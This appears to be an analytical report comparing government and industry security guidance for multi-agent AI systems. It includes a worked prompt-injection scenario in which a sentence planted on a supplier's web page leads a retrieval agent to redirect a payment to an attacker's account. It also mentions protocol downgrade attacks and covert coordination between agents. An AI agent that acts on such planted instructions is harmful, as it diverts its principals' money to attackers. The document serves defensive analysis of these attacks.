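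*Safeguarding AI Agents*, a guide that Fu, Chen and colleagues wrote for the security company Palo Alto Networks with a coordination team from Google, takes a similar position. It describes A2A as designed for secure interactions and attributes the risks to how companies implement and use it. That is only partly fair. The protocol's designers made signatures optional and only recommended checking the server's certificate, so a company that follows every compulsory rule can still connect to a fake server.

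### Where a vendor's controls stop

A platform can log, restrict and stop only the agents it hosts, so its controls are mainly for a single organisation, in the Australian report's terms.

A2A helps a little beyond that point. The server gives each task a number, which both companies can record and later use to match their logs. This works for only one hand-off. If the supplier's agent passes the work to a third company, that company's agent creates a task with a different number, and the supplier's agent may hold the only record linking the two tasks. Ghumare adds that developers often monitor A2A messages and tool calls separately, which makes a single request hard to follow even within one company.

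A company can also ask another agent to cancel a task, but the protocol does not guarantee success. The other agent may have finished already or may not support cancellation. For a purchase, the company would still need the cancellation period that Gradient Institute recommends.

Payments are the clearest case of vendors developing controls that work across companies. Google Cloud and PayPal are developing the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which adds payment authorisation when a shopping agent and a merchant's agent discuss products and prices over A2A. Both sides have to support AP2, so the invoice company could not impose it on a supplier that only accepts bank transfers.

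Large platforms can set common rules more easily. Huawei uses A2A between its phone assistant, Celia, and the agents inside apps. Tencent's WeChat is among the first major apps to connect, which lets users send messages or start calls through Celia. The Agentic AI Foundation says that this process uses "dual authorization", but doesn't explain who gives the two approvals. Huawei can make app developers follow its terms because it controls the operating system, whereas a company with three invoice agents has no such power over its suppliers.

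### Speed, review and commercial interest

Industry groups have responded to multi-agent AI much faster than governments. OWASP's multi-agent guide and Huang and Habler's analysis both appeared in the month Google launched A2A, a year before the Five Eyes guidance.

The early documents also go out of date quickly. Huang and Habler's analysis gives a location for agent cards that A2A changed in July 2025, and uses operation names that A2A version 1.0 replaced. OWASP published a second version of its guide to securing agentic applications by November 2026, but its multi-agent guide is still at version 1.0. Readers should check which version of A2A any advice covers before copying its settings.

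Frequent revision also creates work for developers. Version 1.0 broke software written for version 0.3, and Ghumare reports that the official JavaScript toolkit took four months to catch up. The official toolkits can support both versions during the change, but Huang and Habler warn that an attacker may force agents to use an older, less secure version. A company should switch off the old version once its partners have moved to the new one, and a contract that requires A2A should name the version.

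The amount of review varies widely. For the Top 10, OWASP names reviewers from Microsoft, AWS, Oracle and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI. The MAESTRO analysis of A2A is a blog post by two people. Even the better-reviewed documents have gaps. *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* (Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) found that the multi-agent guide did not adequately model several failures, including unsafe delegation, covert coordination between agents and reasoning breakdowns between an agent that plans and one that carries out the plan. The paper was published four months after the guide. Another advantage of moving quickly is that critics can respond while developers are still choosing their designs.

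Many of the people involved have something to sell. Huang runs a company called DistributedApps.ai, and Aikido, PointGuard AI, Fidelis Security and Palo Alto Networks all publish summaries of the OWASP list and sell security products. Their accounts of ASI07 are broadly consistent, and a company can implement the mitigations Aikido lists without buying from any of them. Commercial interest is more likely to affect which measures get attention, because a vendor can sell a product that monitors messages but earns nothing when a company gives its payments agent fewer powers.

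None of this material has official standing, but it is not entirely separate from government guidance. Sotiropoulos (2026), who co-leads OWASP's work on agents, also wrote the implementation guide for the UK government's AI cybersecurity code, which is now part of the ETSI standard. Agreement between OWASP and a government may therefore partly reflect shared authors, as with the agencies' joint documents.

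OWASP has mapped 51 vulnerabilities in generative AI to controls in established security and compliance frameworks to make its lists easier to use in formal audits, according to its *Resources Library*. A company already audited under one of those frameworks can use the mapping to find the relevant control. The auditor will then test the control as worded in the framework, and that wording may be much less specific about agents than the OWASP entry.

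## The documents compared on one attack

OWASP's entries are more specific about agents than most audit frameworks, but following them may not make a company safer. Applying all the main documents to the same attack gives a better idea of what each is good for.

Suppose a company's retrieval agent reads a supplier's web pages before each payment, in case the terms have changed. An attacker has planted a sentence on one page telling readers to send all payments to a new bank account, whose details it gives. The retrieval agent treats the sentence as an instruction and passes it to the orchestrator. The orchestrator asks the supplier's own billing agent to confirm the latest invoice, for $4,200, and it does. The payments agent then sends the money to the attacker.

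The billing agent correctly confirmed that the supplier had sent an invoice for $4,200. Nobody asked it about the account number, which was the only false detail, so its confirmation made the payment look safer than it was.

Two safeguards against the forged invoice would also stop this attack: taking account numbers only from protected supplier records, and phoning the supplier before anyone changes them. The table shows how far each document would help a company adopt these safeguards. "Partly" means that a document covers some of the attack or leaves a necessary decision to the reader.

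| Document | Covers the risk? | Identifies who must act? | Gives a measure specific enough to build? | Explains how to check it? | Applies to another company's agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addendum | Yes: it follows untrusted data from agent to agent | Partly: system owners must act, but they may not control the supplier's agent | Yes: a company can map the route from the web page to the payment and choose controls along it | Partly: the company scores the risk again, but the score is a judgement | Partly: the company can map the supplier's agent only as a closed box |
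| IMDA framework | Yes: it covers prompt injection and false data that spreads | Yes: the deployer is accountable, and five other parties have roles | Partly: it recommends limits in software, but the company chooses them | Partly: it recommends tests with one agent compromised, but no number of runs | Partly: the company depends on its contract and on what the supplier reveals |
| Five Eyes guidance | Yes: in one scenario, a tool's instructions compromise an agent that others trust | Partly: each chapter on best practices has a main audience, but few practices have an owner | Partly: it recommends signed commands and separate roles, but no rule for account numbers | Partly: it recommends attacking the agents as a group, but sets no pass mark | Partly: it covers outside components, but the registry and logs need a common operator |
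| Gradient Institute report | Yes: it covers false information passed between agents | Yes: it identifies who could act on each risk | Partly: a company can fix its message formats now, but other measures need shared services | No: comprehensive standards for such tests do not exist | Yes: this is its main subject |
| NIST catalogue and drafts | Partly: a draft taxonomy covers attacks on agents, but the multi-agent overlay is unpublished | Partly: the organisation running the system must act, but no draft divides duties along a chain | Partly: it requires access control, but the organisation writes the payment rule | Partly: auditors have procedures for existing controls, but not for delegation chains | Partly: the planned definition fits a cooperative supplier's agent, but not a dishonest one |
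| BSI and ANSSI principles | Partly: they cover evasion and poisoning in language-model systems generally | Partly: they address architects, operators and authorities, who must divide the work | Partly: they restrict inputs and outputs, but name no technology | No: the company has to set its own targets first | Partly: both companies must accept the same proof of identity |
| OWASP lists | Yes: they have entries for messages between agents and for cascading failures | No: they do not divide the work between companies | Partly: developers can build the message checks, but a genuine agent's false message passes them | Partly: a mapping leads to controls that auditors know, but their wording may not fit agents | Partly: the supplier has to adopt the same checks |
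| Huang and Habler on A2A | Partly: they analyse fake servers closely, but misused authority only briefly | No: they list mitigations without assigning them | Partly: signed cards identify the supplier's agent, but do not confirm the account | No: they rate threats, but do not test the mitigations | Yes: A2A connects agents from different companies |
| A2A specification | Partly: developers must clean inputs, but no rule covers a false instruction that agents pass on | Yes: many rules apply specifically to the client or the server | Partly: it requires authorisation checks, but developers write the rules | Partly: an auditor can test most compulsory rules, but not a promise to prevent all injection | Yes: if both companies use the protocol |

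A different attack would change some of these judgements. The OWASP document, for example, would do better against a replayed message because its list includes replay protection.

### Is industry more specific than government?

The only document rated "yes" for a measure specific enough to build comes from a government agency, while Huang and Habler barely cover the abuse of delegated authority. This only partly fits the usual view that governments write general advice and industry writes specific advice.

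Industry documents are most specific about connections between agents. They help a developer check which agent sent a message, whether anyone altered it and whether it has arrived before. In this attack, the retrieval agent sends the orchestrator a false message that is new and unaltered, so a company could implement every check on the connection correctly and still lose $4,200.

Governments are generally more specific about responsibility. IMDA can make the deployer accountable without knowing which protocol the agents use. The A2A specification can require a server to authenticate every request, but it can't assign responsibility within the company for a bad payment. How specific a document is therefore depends more on what its publisher controls or knows well than on whether the publisher is a government body.

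Neither group gives a firm rule about where an account number may come from, perhaps because that looks like a question for accountants. Many finance departments already phone a supplier before changing its bank details, and the company could have kept doing this when it brought in agents.

The Five Eyes guidance comes closest to preventing the loss with some of its most general advice, which is to confirm the critical parts of an agent's output against multiple sources. A careful reader would conclude that the account number is critical and check it against the supplier records. But the general wording does not warn against counting the web page and the billing agent as two sources, so a less careful reader could do that and believe that the company had followed the advice.

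No document gets a "yes" for explaining how to check a measure. One reason, according to the six agencies, is that evaluations of agents can be sensitive to small changes in wording, vary by scenario and only partly capture real conditions, which can make reliable validation "nearly impossible".

That fairly describes tests of a model's judgement, but the best measure against this attack doesn't rely on a model. If ordinary software looks up the account, a tester can put a false number on a test page and see where a test payment goes. The software should give the same result every time, so the company would learn a lot from one test for each way a number can enter the system. The agencies could have published tests like this for their simpler controls without waiting for the science of evaluation to mature.

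Gradient Institute deals best with agents from different companies, but it does not examine cases in which a person breaks rules that the parties have agreed. Its analysis would therefore not cover a case in which the supplier's own staff set the billing agent to confirm false invoices, in breach of their agreement with the company. The company would have to rely on its contract and perhaps go to the police.

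### Borrowing between governments and industry

The Addendum is detailed partly because CSA Singapore reused other people's work. It took 15 threats from OWASP, including poisoned communication between agents. Its autonomy levels came from NVIDIA, and a table on A2A came from the Cloud Security Alliance. CSA Singapore seems to have contributed mainly the procedure that joins these parts, along with worked examples at different levels of autonomy. Reusing existing work was probably a good use of a small country's resources, because companies already knew the OWASP list and a new government list would have given them two sets of names for the same threats.

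The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore says it developed the Addendum with industry, government and international partners, whom it thanks on its web page but does not name. AmChamSG commented on two further protocols for agents, ACP and ANP, and on the ISO 42001 standard, and the final version mentions all three. The chamber may have had some influence, but others may have made the same suggestions.

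IMDA drew on a wider range of sources. Besides the arrangements it adapted from AWS, it based its diagram of an agent's parts on the draft Addendum and on work by Anthropic and GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency. It took the distinction between what an agent can do and how freely it can decide from the World Economic Forum. It cites work published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University for its four levels of human involvement.

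Companies also have their own reasons for contributing to government documents. When IMDA launched its framework, Computer Weekly quoted a Google representative who pointed to the company's work on A2A and its payments protocol and said Google looked forward to contributing best practices. Version 1.5 includes a case study from Google, which can spare staff for this more easily than a small firm with three invoice agents can.

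The Five Eyes agencies mostly refer readers to industry material instead of building it into their own guidance. In the chapter on future risks, they warn that OWASP's list for language models and MITRE ATLAS focus on weaknesses in those models and may miss some attacks unique to agents. That warning doesn't fully fit with their list of further resources, which includes OWASP's Agentic Top 10, because the Agentic Top 10 had already filled part of that gap.

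Governments borrow lists of threats from industry, and companies then reuse the governments' guidance. Forrester used the Five Eyes guidance to promote its own framework. LatticeFlow AI's *IMDA / Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* breaks IMDA's text into 18 risks and 94 controls.

Borrowing this material saves effort but can also carry over its mistakes. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt found that OWASP's multi-agent guide, which uses the same threats, did not adequately model unsafe delegation. A government that relies on those threats alone may have the same gap. The Cloud Security Alliance's analysis of A2A dates from April 2025, and the protocol has changed since. If a borrowed table is out of date, the Addendum repeats the error, and readers may trust it more because a government agency published it.

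### The case for general guidance

One good reason for agencies to avoid detail is that general advice stays useful for longer. "Confirm critical facts against multiple sources" will probably still be sound advice when nobody uses A2A. By contrast, the location of an A2A agent card changed within three months of Huang and Habler's analysis. A government department that needs several agencies or countries to approve each revision cannot update its guidance that quickly.

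General advice also fits more kinds of systems. A rule that a person must approve every payment above $5,000 would barely affect a bakery, but it could stop a shipping company from working, and it would be irrelevant to a hospital whose agents order medicines. A published threshold also helps attackers, who can ask for $4,900 to avoid the approval step.

An agency may also want to avoid favouring a vendor. If a government required A2A, it would help the companies that sell A2A services and make it harder for a better protocol to replace it. IMDA handles this reasonably well for agents that shop and pay, by listing protocols from OpenAI, Alipay and Google without choosing one. But borrowing material makes complete neutrality difficult, because many of IMDA's footnotes link to companies that sell models or hosting, and readers looking for technical help will naturally follow them.

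These arguments are stronger against including fixed numbers and named products than against explaining a measure properly. The agencies could have given the two account checks as an example without naming a product or setting a threshold, and the example would have gone out of date slowly.

### The case against it

An auditor cannot check whether a company followed advice that leaves the important decisions open. If the company has to "confirm critical facts", the auditor first needs to know which facts are critical, and the company has a reason to keep that list short. After a loss, the company, its insurer and its supplier could each interpret the advice differently. A precise rule can be wrong, but an auditor can check whether the company followed it.

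LatticeFlow AI counts 94 controls in IMDA's framework. Dividing the text this way makes it easier to assign work and track progress, but doesn't make it ready for auditing. For a checklist item like "Test the agents together", someone still has to choose the number of runs and the pass mark.

A more immediate problem for small organisations is the time it takes to work out what applies to them. Spending half a day on each of the 94 controls would take one employee 47 working days, or more than nine weeks. The Five Eyes guidance, with more than 100 practices, would take longer. The company with three invoice agents might reasonably decide to ignore both documents or give up its agents.

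The order of the Five Eyes guidance makes this worse. It spreads the practices relevant to the poisoned web page across the chapters on design, development and operation. The recommendation that a person approve high-stakes actions first appears in a list about managing third-party components, which a company that built all its own agents might skip. The same list covers the wording of tool descriptions, and the guidance doesn't indicate which matters more, though for most companies human approval surely does.

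Ranking the practices would help readers more than adding detail. The agencies could have named five practices for any company whose agents can spend money, starting with a payment limit that the agents cannot change and a protected list of accounts. A ranking would be wrong for some readers, and the agencies may have worried about being blamed. But readers with limited time will rank the practices anyway, and most know less than the agencies do.

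Inside Privacy's *Singapore issues governance and security guidance for agentic AI* says IMDA's framework and CSA Singapore's discussion paper together give organisations "a structured, operational roadmap". That description suits the framework better than the discussion paper, which is about unsolved problems. Forrester was less satisfied with the Five Eyes guidance because it is so general. Both assessments are short, cover only one country's or one group's documents, and don't test them against a particular attack.

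Singapore has tried to get the benefits of both kinds by publishing in layers. CSA Singapore can revise the Addendum without reopening the principles in its 2024 Guidelines. IMDA also treats its framework as a living document and published version 1.5 about four months after the first version. The drawback is that a company wanting the complete Singaporean position on agents must read at least four documents, plus the discussion paper and the testing kits.

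### Do organisations follow the guidance?

There seems to be no public figure for how many organisations follow any of these documents. The indirect evidence shows interest in them, but not whether organisations comply.

More than 60 companies gave IMDA feedback on the first version of its framework, and more than a dozen organisations, including the bank OCBC, Tencent and Workday, supplied case studies for the next. These organisations volunteered, so they are probably more careful than average. The case studies also describe what each organisation does without showing that the framework changed it. MSD, for example, might have confined its purchased agents to their own software even if IMDA had published nothing.

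Support for a protocol is little better as evidence, because an organisation can be one of the 150 or more that support A2A and still run agents that accept any agent card they receive.

The question would be hard to answer even with a good survey. If 60% of companies replied that they follow the Five Eyes guidance, one of them might have adopted 90 practices and another 10. The second could be safer if its 10 include the account check. The agencies also do not define "low-risk", so a company could truthfully answer that it uses agents only for low-risk tasks.

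Asking about a few specific measures and then testing some of the answers would be more informative. A researcher could ask whether the payments agent can pay an account not in the supplier records, and whether anyone has tried to make it do so. The second question matters because a company may sincerely but wrongly believe its limit works. Large buyers are in a good position to collect this evidence because they can require a supplier to demonstrate the control before they sign a contract.

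Many companies may also have had little reason to act yet. The ten industry experts Gradient Institute consulted reported that organisations rarely connect agents on purpose. A company with one agent that sorts email can sensibly put off most of the advice on delegation. Low uptake among such companies would not mean the guidance had failed, so a useful survey would have to separate them from companies whose agents already send each other work.
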